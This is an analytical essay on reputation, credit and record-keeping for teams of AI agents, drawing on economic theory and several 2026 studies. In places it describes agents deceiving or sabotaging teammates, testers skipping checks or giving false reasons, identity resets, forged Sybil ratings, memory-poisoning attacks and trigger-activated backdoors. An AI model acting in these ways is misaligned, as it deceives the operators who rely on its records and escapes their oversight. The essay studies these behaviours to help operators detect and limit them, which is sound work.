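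If an operator ranks its agents and gives the next job to the best one, an agent that helps a rival lowers its own chances. But individual records can discourage help even without a ranking, as *Career Concerns in Teams* (Auriol, Friebel and Pechlivanos, 2000; published 2002) found in a model. The model extends Holmström's model of career concerns by making an agent's output depend on its teammates' help as well as on its own ability, effort and luck. The operator sees what each agent produces but not who helped, and it encourages help by tying part of each agent's pay to the others' output.

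Suppose the planner receives a fixed fee plus 20% of the value of the coder's output. The planner helps, the coder does better, and the operator concludes that the coder is more capable than it thought. The operator now expects the coder's output on the next job to be worth 2 more, which would earn the planner an extra 0.4. Since the operator pays the planner only enough to keep it from leaving, it cuts the fixed fee by 0.4. But the coder is no more capable than before, so the planner doesn't earn the extra 0.4 and has lost money by helping.

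The loss occurs because the operator sets new terms after each job. If it could commit to the terms of both jobs at the start, the coder's good reputation wouldn't hurt the planner. An operator that can't commit in this way should tie more of the pay to the team's output and less to individual output. Agents that won't work with the same teammates again don't have this problem, because their teammates' reputations don't affect their later pay. This is surprising, since one might expect temporary colleagues to help less.

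In *Career Concerns in Teams*, only effort can help a teammate. *Team Production, Endogenous Learning about Abilities and Career Concerns* (2020) covers teams in which a worker's ability also affects teammates' output. Workers may then help or sabotage their colleagues to bias what the market learns about their own ability.

This could happen with AI agents only if the provider renegotiated its fee between jobs, its agent returned to the same team, and the operator failed to notice the help. An operator that logs messages and shared files can often notice it. If one provider supplies both agents, its gain from the coder's better reputation may make up for its loss on the planner's fee.

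### How naming contributors can lead to sabotage

Agents may not work harder when an operator reveals more about who did what. *From Team Spirit to Jealousy* (Koch and Morgenstern, 2005) shows that naming the contributors can weaken the incentive to work, because it can lead to sabotage. The paper compares three kinds of record for a team of two. A performance record shows only whether the project succeeded. A team record adds the quality of the two contributions, but not who made which. Individual records also name who made each contribution.

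Each worker can always do its task by a routine method. A talented worker that makes an effort may also discover a better method, but can use it only if its teammate cooperates. If either refuses, both contributions are routine, and outsiders can't see that anyone refused. The two workers then separate, and each one's pay depends on how likely it seems to be talented.

Suppose half of all workers are talented, and effort gives a talented worker a 50% chance of discovering a better method. The project succeeds 25% of the time if both contributions are routine, 50% if one uses a better method, and always if both do. A worker known to be talented later earns 100 more than one known not to be. Neither worker gets anything from the project itself. Koch and Morgenstern's formulas then give the highest cost at which talented workers still make the effort.

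| Record | Highest cost of effort | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Performance record | 2.6 | No |
| Team record | 16.7 | No |
| Individual records | 6.7 | Yes |
| Individual records, if sabotage were impossible | 33.3 | No |

A team record discourages free-riding better than a performance record because a good contribution improves the workers' reputations even if the project fails. But the workers share that improvement, so they still have some incentive to free-ride. Adding names to the record would remove that incentive and double the incentive to contribute, if neither worker could block the other.

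When the record names each worker, a worker that has found nothing looks bad beside a teammate that has made a discovery. Outsiders would put its chance of being talented at 33%. If it refuses to cooperate, both contributions look routine. Outsiders know that such refusals happen, so they consider that this worker may have been the victim and put its chance at 47%. The worker therefore improves its reputation by refusing. A talented worker's discovery is then wasted unless its teammate has made one too, which makes effort less worthwhile. This waste occurs in the 37.5% of projects where exactly one of the two makes a discovery. Under the anonymous team record, a refusal would lower both workers' estimated chances of being talented from 67% to 33%, so neither has a reason to refuse.

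Team records can lead to higher output than individual records even when employers use the records to assign workers to easy or demanding jobs. In an example from Koch and Morgenstern, total output before subtracting the cost of effort is 13.88 with team records, 13.50 with individual records and 12.66 with performance records. Naming individuals would have improved the assignments, but sabotage destroys the information that employers need.

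Paying the team for success makes sabotage costly, so high effort without sabotage becomes possible under individual records, though it isn't guaranteed. In the example with the 100 at stake, no division of the payment can rule out sabotage if success is worth less than about 27. An operator with money of its own can also compensate the less successful worker for cooperating. According to Koch and Morgenstern, such an operator should prefer the team record if reputation alone is enough to motivate effort, and individual records if effort is so demanding that it needs extra pay under either kind of record.

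These results are theoretical. Koch and Morgenstern motivate them by observing that about 85% of co-authored economics papers list authors alphabetically, which hides who contributed most. But there are simpler explanations for that custom, such as avoiding arguments over the order.

In the repair team, the tester could sabotage the coder by rejecting a good fix. It would gain only if its provider lost business when the tester looked worse than the coder, and if the operator couldn't see who had blocked the fix. A log usually shows who rejected a patch, although the tester could give a false reason for rejecting it. Individual records therefore seem reasonable when the operator can have rejections checked. If the operator can't, or if it publishes the records for other operators who can't, it would be safer to report the quality of the contributions without naming the contributors.

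### What teammates notice

Teammates could report things that an operator would miss. In RepuNet, cooperation rose greatly when agents rated and gossiped about each other, but each agent had seen exactly what its partner did. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested a harder case, in which agents had to work out from a teammate's behaviour that something was wrong.

Four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini played a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Two of them fetched ingredients, the third moved slices to the pots, and the fourth cooked and served. They had 180 seconds to serve as many soups as possible and could send messages while they worked. In most runs, one of the agents fetching ingredients had hidden instructions to misbehave, which it followed about 30% of the time. A Reneger promised one thing and did another. A Misallocator took over its teammates' jobs.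 A Disruptor left half-finished items on distant tables, so that the others had to walk further. The researchers tested healthy teams and teams with each kind of misbehaving agent on three maps, with two versions of the monitoring instructions. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 720 runs.

The table covers the runs with the milder instructions, which told agents to point out bottlenecks and ask the relevant teammate about them. Healthy teams served 7.4 soups on average.

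| | Reneger | Misallocator | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soups served | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Actions before a teammate voiced a concern | 47 | 42 | 77 |
| Teams that blamed the right agent | 90% | 88% | 97% |
| Teams that blamed it and described the problem in one message | 61% | 54% | 31% |
| Teams that also said what to do, in the same message | 12% | 20% | 13% |

Nearly all the teams blamed the right agent at some point, but the researchers coded messages only in teams with a misbehaving agent. Their figures therefore can't show how often a team without one would have blamed the same player, whose ingredients everyone else was waiting for.

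Blame often helped little. Teams with a Disruptor blamed it most often but showed no clear recovery afterwards. They tended to repeat a request, such as for tomato slices, without adding anything new, because the cause of the shortage lay several steps earlier. Teams with a Reneger recovered best. A teammate could compare the Reneger's promise with the state of the kitchen and say, for instance, that the tomatoes were already in the pot. In 48.3% of the corrective messages in these teams, the speaker changed its own plans instead of giving the Reneger orders. Teammates could not correct the misbehaving agent's actions, so they could recover only by working around it.

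Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover only when blame and diagnosis come in the same message. The evidence for this is weaker than the naming rates. Their averages imply that teams with a Reneger served 6.4 soups when they gave a diagnosis with the blame and about 4.8 when they gave blame alone. For the other two kinds, the difference was about half a soup. The researchers also didn't control which teams gave a diagnosis, so the more capable teams may have been better at both diagnosing and cooking, or the problem may have been easier to diagnose in the runs where it was easier to work around.

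How quickly teams identified the misbehaving agent also depended on its role. In a smaller test, they took 72–77 actions to name a Disruptor that fetched ingredients, but 118–138 to name one that worked at the pots or served. Heo and colleagues think that teammates first blamed the agents that fetched ingredients. A record based on such complaints would penalise the wrong agent when the Disruptor had another role.

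When Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 replaced GPT-5.4 mini, the Disruptor again took the longest to be noticed and did the most damage. But none of the three kinds of agent was free-riding for gain, and the Misallocator did too much. An agent that quietly skips checks might be harder to catch, because it leaves no misplaced items.

### The cost of looking for someone to blame

The second version of the instructions told agents to identify who was causing a breakdown and to address that agent directly. In healthy teams, this cut output from 8.0 soups to 5.0, a loss of 37.5%. In their messages, agents treated ordinary delays as a teammate's fault. Each accusation interrupted both the agent making it and the agent answering it.

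The stronger instructions made no significant difference to teams with a Reneger. Output rose from 5.0 to 6.5 in teams with a Misallocator and from 2.7 to 4.8 in teams with a Disruptor. These gains are doubtful, because the starting figures don't match the averages of 6.3 and 4.7 that the researchers report elsewhere for the milder instructions. Measured against those averages, the gains almost disappear. Healthy teams still show a loss when measured the same way, though it is 32% rather than 37.5%.

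Most teams in practice are presumably healthy most of the time, so this drawback would affect nearly every job. It may be smaller in work that can pause for discussion, like software repair. An operator could avoid the interruptions by asking for reports only after the job, or by having software watch for stalled work, but false accusations would still get into the record.

### How agents divide credit and blame

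After a job, an operator could ask the agents who was responsible for the result. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked this of 400 pairs of agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. The agents played a game that 764 people had also played. Each player chose one of nine positions, and the pair went to the midpoint of the two choices. Further positions offered more reward but a greater risk of capture by a predator. After each round, both players divided the credit for a reward, or the blame for a capture, on a scale from 0 to 1.

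People claimed 0.081 more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. The difference was 0.031 for the agents, so they were less biased in their own favour. Like people, the agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. But after a capture, people gave more weight to who had taken the risk, while the agents gave it less. That is a drawback for performance records, because an operator most needs to know who was responsible when something has gone wrong.

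The agents' answers were also a poor guide to their behaviour. People who were less biased in their own favour also gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing a position. This link was weaker among the agents, and it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

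The small bias isn't very reassuring either, because the two agents shared every reward equally, whatever they said about responsibility, so neither could gain by shifting blame. If their answers decided who got the next job, an agent that responds to payoffs would have a reason to blame the other. The experiment also used a single model with assigned attitudes to risk, and newer models may answer differently.

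### Choosing who writes the record

Teammates' reports are probably most useful as claims for the operator to check. The operator can quickly confirm from the log that a tester reported a pass without opening the changed file, but can't look up a complaint that the tester is lazy. An operator could ask teammates to name the skipped step as well as the agent, and record only confirmed complaints. This would also make it harder to ruin a rival's record with forged ratings. Operators have reasons to misreport too, since one that pays by results can save money by marking good work as a failure.

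| Who writes the record | What the rater sees | What it gains by misreporting | What monitoring costs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, from the result alone | Whether the patch works, but not who was responsible | Lower payments, if it pays by results | Almost nothing beyond testing the patch | For a team record, when the supplier of the team can remove free-riders |
| Operator, from logs and reruns | Individual steps, or the result without one agent | Lower payments, if it pays by results | Time to read logs and many repeated runs, especially for Shapley credit | For individual records, on valuable jobs or a sample of ordinary ones |
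| Teammates, during the job | Behaviour as it happens, though often only the symptoms of a problem | An excuse for its own failures, or an advantage over a rival | Interruptions, which cost healthy kitchen teams about a third of their output | When a fault would do serious damage before the job ends |
| Teammates, after the job | The finished work and the messages they received | The same, and more if ratings decide who gets the next job | A short report from each agent, and time to check it | When the log can confirm or refute what they report |
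| The agent itself | Its own steps, including some that its teammates can't see | More credit and less blame | A short report, and time to check it | Only as a guide to what the operator should inspect |

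## Keeping a record tied to the agent that earned it

Even an accurate record can mislead an operator if it describes a different agent from the one that does the next job. Suppose a tester has checked 300 patches carefully, and its provider then moves it to a cheaper model without changing its name. An operator that looks up the name finds 300 good results, all from the old model. A provider whose tester has a bad record can also abandon the name and offer the same tester under a new one, which is known as an identity reset.

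### What the record names

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes three parts of an agent built on a language model: the model, the harness that turns its outputs into actions, and the scaffold that gives it tools, memory and other services. A change to any of these can alter the agent's work. For example, Claude Code's creator blamed the product's drop in performance on design changes, which left its name unchanged.

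A record can name one of the parts, all of them together, an account, or the provider.

| The record names | What can change while the name stays the same | What an update does to old evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model version | The prompt, the tools, the memory and the provider | A new version starts without a record, and its predecessor's results may be a poor guide |
| A full configuration of model, prompt, tools and memory | Nothing, if the operator can verify it | Every edit starts a new record, so records stay short |
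| An account | Everything, sometimes including the owner | The record continues, but may describe an agent that no longer exists |
| A provider | Any of its agents | The record continues, and says more about the provider's conduct than about a particular agent |

Records of model versions are easy to share, but they lump together very different agents. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites an index of AI agents in which most products ran on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini) and differed in their configuration. An operator also can't assume that a new version will behave like the last one. In Affonso's games, one small OpenAI model cooperated far less than its predecessor.

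Tying the record to the full configuration is the most exact option, but a provider would then lose its record for correcting a typing error in a prompt. It makes more sense to discount old results according to the size of the change. In the earlier example of Holmström's model, the variance of the operator's belief about an agent's ability falls from 1 to 1/10 after nine results. Suppose the operator thinks an update could have shifted that ability by an amount with a variance of 1/10. The total variance rises to 1/5, the same as after four results, so the update has in effect erased five of the nine. A shift with a variance of 9/10 would erase all of them. The operator can estimate the size of the shift by giving the new version some old jobs with known answers.

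This works only if the operator knows that something has changed. Providers often update models without notice, and Google's protocol for communication between agents deliberately hides how an agent works, showing only a description that its provider writes. Someone other than the provider may also change the agent. In one attack that Hu and colleagues describe, ordinary queries planted false memories in agents with a success rate of 98.2%.

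### Whether agents have an identity at all

Hu and colleagues think record-keeping is only part of a much larger problem, because reputation depends on eight conditions. The agent must persist over time, its past behaviour must predict its future behaviour, and it must deal with others repeatedly. Both sides must remember what happened, and third parties must be able to observe it. A bad reputation must harm the agent, a new identity must be hard to get, and others must learn from seeing someone punished. People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body, which persists, suffers and can't be copied.

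Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents lack this foundation. A provider can replace any part of an agent, and a new prompt can give it a different character. The agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so punishment has no lasting effect on it beyond the text in its context. Copying an agent costs almost nothing. They compare giving an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose behaviour may come from different identities at different times. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents and that operators should constrain and monitor them instead.

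They describe three ways to exploit the weak link between an agent's name and its configuration. A provider can change the configuration without changing the name, or give the same configuration a new name. Someone else can also copy a trusted agent, modify it, and benefit from the copy's resemblance to the original.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it, because several of the eight conditions concern only motivation. An operator that uses records just to choose the better of two testers needs the tester to persist, behave consistently and leave observable results, but not to fear exclusion or learn from the punishment of others. Fixed weights help here, because a tester that learns nothing from its jobs is likely to do the next one much as it did the last. Hu and colleagues likewise warn that continual learning would make an agent's behaviour less stable.

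Hu and colleagues' claim about punishment is also too broad. They cite brain studies in which social exclusion activates a region involved in physical pain, but the economic theories of reputation require only that whoever decides how much effort to make loses something by making too little. A provider that loses $100 in revenue meets that condition without feeling pain. Their point that a lesson disappears when the context resets is a reason not to rely on prompts for motivation, but a provider can still change its agent to win back customers, and a developer can still feed records back into training.

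Some of their evidence on changing characters comes from settings unlike joint work. For example, they cite a finding that therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their usual character about seven times faster. A more serious worry for operators is an agent that behaves well until a particular trigger appears, as researchers have trained some experimental models to do. A long record of small jobs would not reveal such an agent, though it also would not reveal a dishonest employee who waits for a big enough opportunity.

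Hu and colleagues say reputation raised cooperation so much in RepuNet because its agents had persistent names, stable configurations and no adversaries. But an operator can often create those conditions in its own team. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The argument against reputation is strong for open environments but weak where one organisation controls all the agents and can log every change. Even the remedy Hu and colleagues propose includes a kind of record, since it would require cryptographic proof of an agent's configuration and reset the agent's reputation whenever that configuration changes.

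### Holding the provider responsible

Because agents are easy to alter and replace, an operator can instead keep a record of the company that provides them. A provider that secretly switches the tester to a cheaper model damages its own record, and it can't escape that record by renaming the tester. A stranger's copy of the tester doesn't benefit from the record, because it comes from a different provider.

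Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable companies behind them. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the person nominally in charge may take the blame despite having had little understanding or control. It would fail entirely for abandoned agents that are still running, or for agents that pay for their own computation and answer to no one. They say the market is moving in this direction, and mention one legal proposal for dealing with it: having AI systems run special corporations that people own.

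That would be a problem for governments, but an operator assembling a team can refuse to hire an agent without an identifiable provider. Hu and colleagues' own account of corporate reputation supports refusing. They say that companies' reputations work, even though companies have no bodies, because shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses. A company that supplies AI agents also has shareholders, executives and employees who bear its losses.

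A provider's record is weak evidence about a new tester from a company known for its coders, and it can leave a reformed provider in the trap that Tirole described. A dishonest provider may also set up a new company to escape its record, although this usually costs more than opening an account. It therefore seems best to record both the configuration and the provider. The configuration helps the operator predict the quality of the next patch, and the provider's name attaches the consequences to a company that could lose revenue.

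### Why cheap names are expensive for newcomers

The problem of replaceable names is older than AI agents. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed it in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). According to Hu and colleagues' summary, when anyone can enter under a new name, no stable arrangement does better than one that makes newcomers start at a disadvantage.

Suppose operators pay an established tester $5 more per job than a newcomer, and a newcomer needs 20 jobs to become established. An established tester that cheats and then changes its name gives up 20 × $5 = $100. An honest newcomer also earns $100 less than it would if operators trusted it from the start, because they can't distinguish it from a cheat that has come back under a new name.

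If operators paid newcomers the full rate from the first job, honest newcomers would gain the $100, but a cheat would lose nothing by changing its name. The only deterrent is the worse treatment of new names, so operators can't remove the dues and keep the deterrent. Hu and colleagues write in one place that cooperation collapses when names cost nothing. That seems too strong, because dues can sustain cooperation. Honest newcomers bear much of the cost, though, and the operator bears some too if good providers stay away because they don't expect enough work to recover their dues.

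Trial work for newcomers can shorten the period of distrust, but it also lets a capable cheat return sooner. If the operator can instead check the identity of a newcomer's provider and confirm that the provider has not previously traded under another name, it can trust the newcomer earlier without letting cheats back in.

### When cheating pays

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent's choice between protecting its reputation and exploiting it for money. Reputation has two parts, the agent's average score and the depth of the record behind that score, and both bring in business. In each period the agent can either work honestly for a fee, choosing how much effort to make, or cheat once, taking part of the money customers have entrusted to it and starting again with a poor reputation. The market may also require a stake, money that the agent or its provider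 deposits and loses if misconduct is proven.

The paper's condition for cheating contains a dozen or so terms, but rearranging them gives a single comparison. Cheating pays if

immediate gain > lost future income + reset cost + stake.

The immediate gain is what the agent gets from cheating over and above its honest fee, including any costs of honest work it avoids. The lost future income is what the agent would have earned with its old reputation minus what it earns after starting again. The reset cost covers direct expenses such as registering a new name.

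Suppose cheating brings an immediate gain of $60, and a good record is worth $5 per job. If rebuilding the record takes 20 jobs, the agent loses $100 and has no reason to cheat. If it takes only eight jobs, the agent loses $40, so cheating pays unless the reset cost and stake add up to more than $20. A $5 registration fee and a $20 stake would be enough to raise the total cost of cheating to $65.

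In the first case, any one of three changes is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If income recovers steadily over the 20 jobs, instead of all at once at the end, the loss falls from $100 to about $50. If the provider values pay on each job at 90% of the same pay one job earlier, the $100 loss is worth only about $40. If discovery is an even chance instead of a certainty, the expected loss is $50.

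#### How a good reputation can increase temptation

Gatta and colleagues show that a better reputation can make an agent more tempted to cheat, because customers entrust it with more money. In their numerical examples, a dishonest agent can take 70% of the money it handles, while an honest one earns a fee of 6%. An agent handling $100 in each period can therefore take $70 now or earn $6 per period. If it discounts each later period by 10%, the future fees are worth $60, so every extra dollar of business makes cheating more attractive. If it discounts by only 5%, the fees are worth $120 and a better reputation makes it more honest. This calculation leaves out stakes and assumes that reputation changes slowly.

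The danger is greatest for agents that handle payments. A tester has no customer funds to steal, but it could skip its checks on many patches at once before anyone noticed. The operator could limit the damage by capping how much work each agent has at one time, even if the agent has a good record, so that the operator could recover if all of that work went wrong.

The model also shows the risk of averaging proven misconduct into a good record. After 400 good jobs and one deliberate deception, a tester still has a success rate of 99.8%. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally less attractive if the agent has to restart with almost no record than if it keeps its old name with a lower score. After proven misconduct, an operator should therefore close the record instead of averaging the misconduct in, though this punishes the agent only if its new name starts with no reputation.

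#### What a stake costs

Stakes have an advantage over dues, because an honest agent eventually gets the money back. But the agent can't use the money in the meantime, which makes honest business less profitable. Suppose the stake is 30% of the money an agent handles, and locking up a dollar costs 5 cents per period. The stake then costs the agent 1.5 cents per dollar handled, which reduces its 6-cent fee to 4.5 cents. An agent that earns less from extra business has less reason to do good work to attract it. In the model, a larger stake therefore never increases the effort of honest agents and can reduce it. Gatta and colleagues recommend setting the stake no higher than necessary to prevent cheating.

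A stake also requires someone to decide whether an agent misbehaved, so it works best for misconduct that can be verified from logs, such as falsely claiming to have run a security check. As with pay withheld from a failed team, whoever decides shouldn't keep the money.

Holmström predicts that a longer record weakens an agent's motive to work, because each new result changes the operator's belief by less. Gatta and colleagues predict the opposite, because a good score attracts more business when more evidence supports it. The predictions differ because Gatta and colleagues' score gives the latest rating the same weight however long the record is. An operator can keep that weight constant by basing an agent's score mainly on recent jobs, although the score will then be a noisier guide to ability. Neither prediction has been tested on teams of language-model agents.

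### Forged ratings in a public registry

An agent can rebuild its record much faster if it can invent customers. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to forge ratings or gain influence. If 12 forged ratings cut the rebuilding period in the example from 20 jobs to eight, the cheat saves $60.

A forged rating can cost a fraction of a cent. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone can rate it except its owner and those authorised to control it. An owner can get round this restriction by opening another account. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from each registry's launch in January or February 2026 until 13 May.

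| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
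| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At the price on Base, the 12 forged ratings would cost about three cents.

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same first source of funds. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, because a platform that pays its users' first fees would leave the same trace. But the largest groups of these reviewers also moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks automated. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

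It is less clear whether these ratings promoted anyone. For agents that also had ratings from reviewers who had not been flagged, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the suspicious ratings. On Ethereum, the suspicious ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9.1, and on Base they made almost no difference. Much of this activity may have been bulk rating to make the agents look active. Either way, an operator learns very little about the agents' work from the scores.

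The scores would be easy to manipulate even if most ratings were honest. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average, and the software accepts ratings as large as 10^38, positive or negative. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this, but the typical agent would still need only one perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

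Xiong and colleagues recommend a median, which an attacker can't control without forging about as many ratings as there are honest ones. That helps agents with long records more than newcomers. Even so, matching all 1,552 ratings would cost only about $4 at the price on Base.

The standard's designers expected other services to choose credible reviewers and calculate better scores, and never intended the raw average to measure trust. But Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems needed for those scores did not yet exist. The amounts at risk were also small. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, though this was still 259 times the cost of a rating.

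### Ratings based on payments

Xiong and colleagues also want each rating to refer to a real payment or task. Proof of payment isn't enough, though, because a cheat can pay its own agent from another account and lose only the transaction fee. Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no useful reputation score can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all identities alike.

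*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by giving each buyer different ratings, which depend on whom that buyer has already paid. It calculates them from payment records, not reviews. Suppose an operator has paid a planner $10, and another buyer has paid the same planner $6 and a new tester $50. The planner and the other buyer link the operator to the tester. The operator therefore sees a rating of $6 for the tester, the smallest payment in that chain.

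A cheat can create a fake buyer and have it pay the cheat's own tester $50 at almost no cost. But to get the same rating, the fake buyer must also pay the honest planner $6, which the cheat doesn't get back. In the strictest version of Anduin, a tester's rating cannot exceed the total the operator has paid agents it already uses. Many testers may reach that maximum, so Ramji and colleagues also designed two looser versions that distinguish between them better.

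The researchers used 66 million payments made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. The payments covered 16 blockchains, 162,882 buyers and 50,390 providers, but totalled only $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent. For 813 buyers, they tested how well the ratings predicted which new provider each buyer would pay next, and simulated attacks on the ratings.

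One of the looser versions put the right provider first for 23.6% of the buyers, while a ranking by number of customers did so for 3.7%. Manipulating that version cost about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that recommends what similar buyers use.

These results show that Anduin is harder to manipulate than simpler rankings, but not that it identifies good agents. Predicting a purchase is different from predicting the quality of the work. If buyers can't tell that a tester skips its checks, they may keep paying it, and every payment makes it look better to others. Anduin also assumes that the attacker controls none of the agents the buyer already uses, but a patient cheat could get around this by selling the buyer something useful first. A buyer with no payment history has no connections from which to calculate a rating.

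An operator can also accept that some ratings will be wrong and limit the damage. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a network in which participants set limits on how far they trust one another, and a payment goes through only if the payer and recipient have enough unused trust between them. If honest participants extend two trust limits of $10 each to a group of cheats, they have at most $20 at risk, however many false identities the group creates. A good outcome frees the trust for further payments, while a bad one uses it up. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities.

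The network depends on some initial participants being honest, since trust spreads outward from them. Approving an ordinary payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, at least four times the median payment in Anduin's data. That cost makes sense for a $50 software repair but not for a one-cent request.

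## Why pairing an established agent with a newcomer can restore effort

Even a record that no one can forge or abandon stops motivating an agent once everyone knows how good the agent is, because one more result hardly changes their opinion. *Something to Prove* (Bar-Isaac, 2004 working paper; journal version 2007) proposes pairing the established agent with a newcomer whose ability is still in doubt. If outsiders see only their joint output, an established agent that stops working damages the newcomer's reputation, so it has a reason to work as long as it profits from that reputation.

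Teams usually weaken the motive to work, but in this theory an agent that would do nothing alone makes an effort because it has a teammate.

### A senior worker and an untested machine

The simplest version of the theory has a senior worker whose ability everyone knows. Effort costs her c and produces a good unit with probability g. Without effort, the unit is always bad. Customers value a good unit at 1 and a bad one at 0, and they pay before they can judge the quality, so the price equals the probability that the unit is good.

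Her career lasts two periods. In the second, she has no later income to protect, so she makes no effort, and customers, who expect this, pay her nothing. Because they will pay nothing then whatever she does in the first period, she has no reason to make an effort in the first period either. Alone, she earns nothing, even though her effort would produce more than it costs.

Now suppose she can buy a machine that makes one unit per period at no cost. It makes either only good units or only bad ones, and no one knows which. The chance that it is good is λ, so she pays 2λ for it, the value of its expected output over both periods. After the first period, customers learn how many of the two units were good, but not which one she made and which one came from the machine. In the second period, she is effectively retired, and her income comes from the machine's output, which sells for whatever customers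 think it is worth.

Take g = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, and suppose customers expect her to work in the first period. If they then find only one good unit, they think it probably came from her, since she rarely fails. They put the chance that the machine is good at

(1 − g)λ / [(1 − g)λ + g(1 − λ)] = 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%.

| Good units in the first period | Machine's price in the second period | Probability if she works | Probability if she idles |
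|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 50% |

If she works, the machine's output sells for 0.5 on average in the second period. If she idles, it sells for only 0.05, because her idling makes even a good machine appear to have failed. Idling costs her 0.45, so she works if the effort costs less than that.

The general condition follows in the same way. If she works, the average price in the second period is λ, because good and bad news about the machine balance out. If she idles, a good unit appears only when the machine is good, and customers then give the machine only the reduced chance in the formula above. The difference between the two average prices must exceed the cost of effort:

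λg(1 − λ) / [(1 − g)λ + g(1 − λ)] > c.

When this holds, her total profit is g − c, or 0.8 if effort costs 0.1. On average, she only recovers the price of the machine, so all of her profit comes from being able to convince customers that she will work.

Bar-Isaac points out that the result holds only if customers cannot see who made each unit. If they could see that the machine made the only good unit, they would pay full price for its next one, and the senior could idle without harming its reputation.

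### How much doubt is enough

The table shows the highest effort cost at which the senior still works, for seniors who succeed 90% and 60% of the time when they try.

| Chance that the machine is good | Senior succeeds 90% of the time | Senior succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The senior works only if there is enough doubt about whether the machine is good. A machine that is almost certainly bad has no reputation to lose, and if it is almost certainly good, customers blame a missing unit on the senior's bad luck. How much doubt she needs depends on how reliable she is. If effort costs 0.1, the senior who succeeds 90% of the time works as long as the machine's chance of being good is between about 10% and 99%. For the less reliable senior, the upper limit is about 93%, because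 a missing unit is more likely to be her own failure.

Whether she works also depends on what customers expect. If they expect her to idle, they will take a single good unit as proof that the machine is good, so she can gain by working and letting her own unit pass for the machine's. This helps her only when the machine is bad and she succeeds, so it is worth g(1 − λ). If that is more than c, she will work, and customers can't keep expecting her to idle. With g = 0.9 and c = 0.1, this happens when the machine has less than an 89% chance of being good. Between 89% and 99%, she works only if customers expect her to.

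The arrangement can be unfair to the newcomer. Even a hard-working senior agent fails one time in ten, and in the first example, customers then believe there is a 10% chance that the newcomer is good, even if it is.

It can also stop working quickly. In that example, customers put the machine's chance at 100%, 10% or zero after the first period. None of these leaves enough doubt to motivate a second senior who buys the machine and faces a cost of 0.1. Customers would stay unsure about an AI newcomer for longer if its results depended partly on luck, but an operator would still have to replace it eventually.

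### Juniors who later buy the firm

Unlike a machine, a junior worker needs motivation. In Bar-Isaac's fuller model, every agent works for two periods and then retires. A competent agent that makes an effort always produces a good unit, while an incompetent one never does. New agents don't know whether they are competent. An agent can start a firm alone or join one that an established agent owns. The owner offers the junior a wage and a price at which the junior can buy the firm at the end of the period. Neither the wage nor the price can depend on quality, because no court could verify it.

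If the owner and the junior both succeed, customers know that the junior is competent. The junior then buys the firm and hires a junior of its own. If only one of them succeeds, the junior leaves. Both therefore work so that the owner can sell the firm to the junior.

The sale price has to motivate both the owner and the junior. Suppose half of all new agents are competent and effort costs 0.05. Failed agents can move elsewhere and pose as new ones, so only a third of the apparent newcomers are competent. An owner that works will find a buyer one time in three, so the price must be at least 0.15 to make the effort worthwhile. If the price is above about 0.39, the junior keeps too little of the benefit of success and won't work. Any price in between can motivate both.

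Bar-Isaac's condition for such a price to exist can be rearranged as

c ≤ 2λ(1 − λ) / [(2 − λ)(3 + λ)].

The right-hand side never exceeds about 0.096, so effort in this model can cost at most about a tenth of what a good unit is worth. The limit was much higher for the machine's owner, who didn't have to leave the machine any reward.

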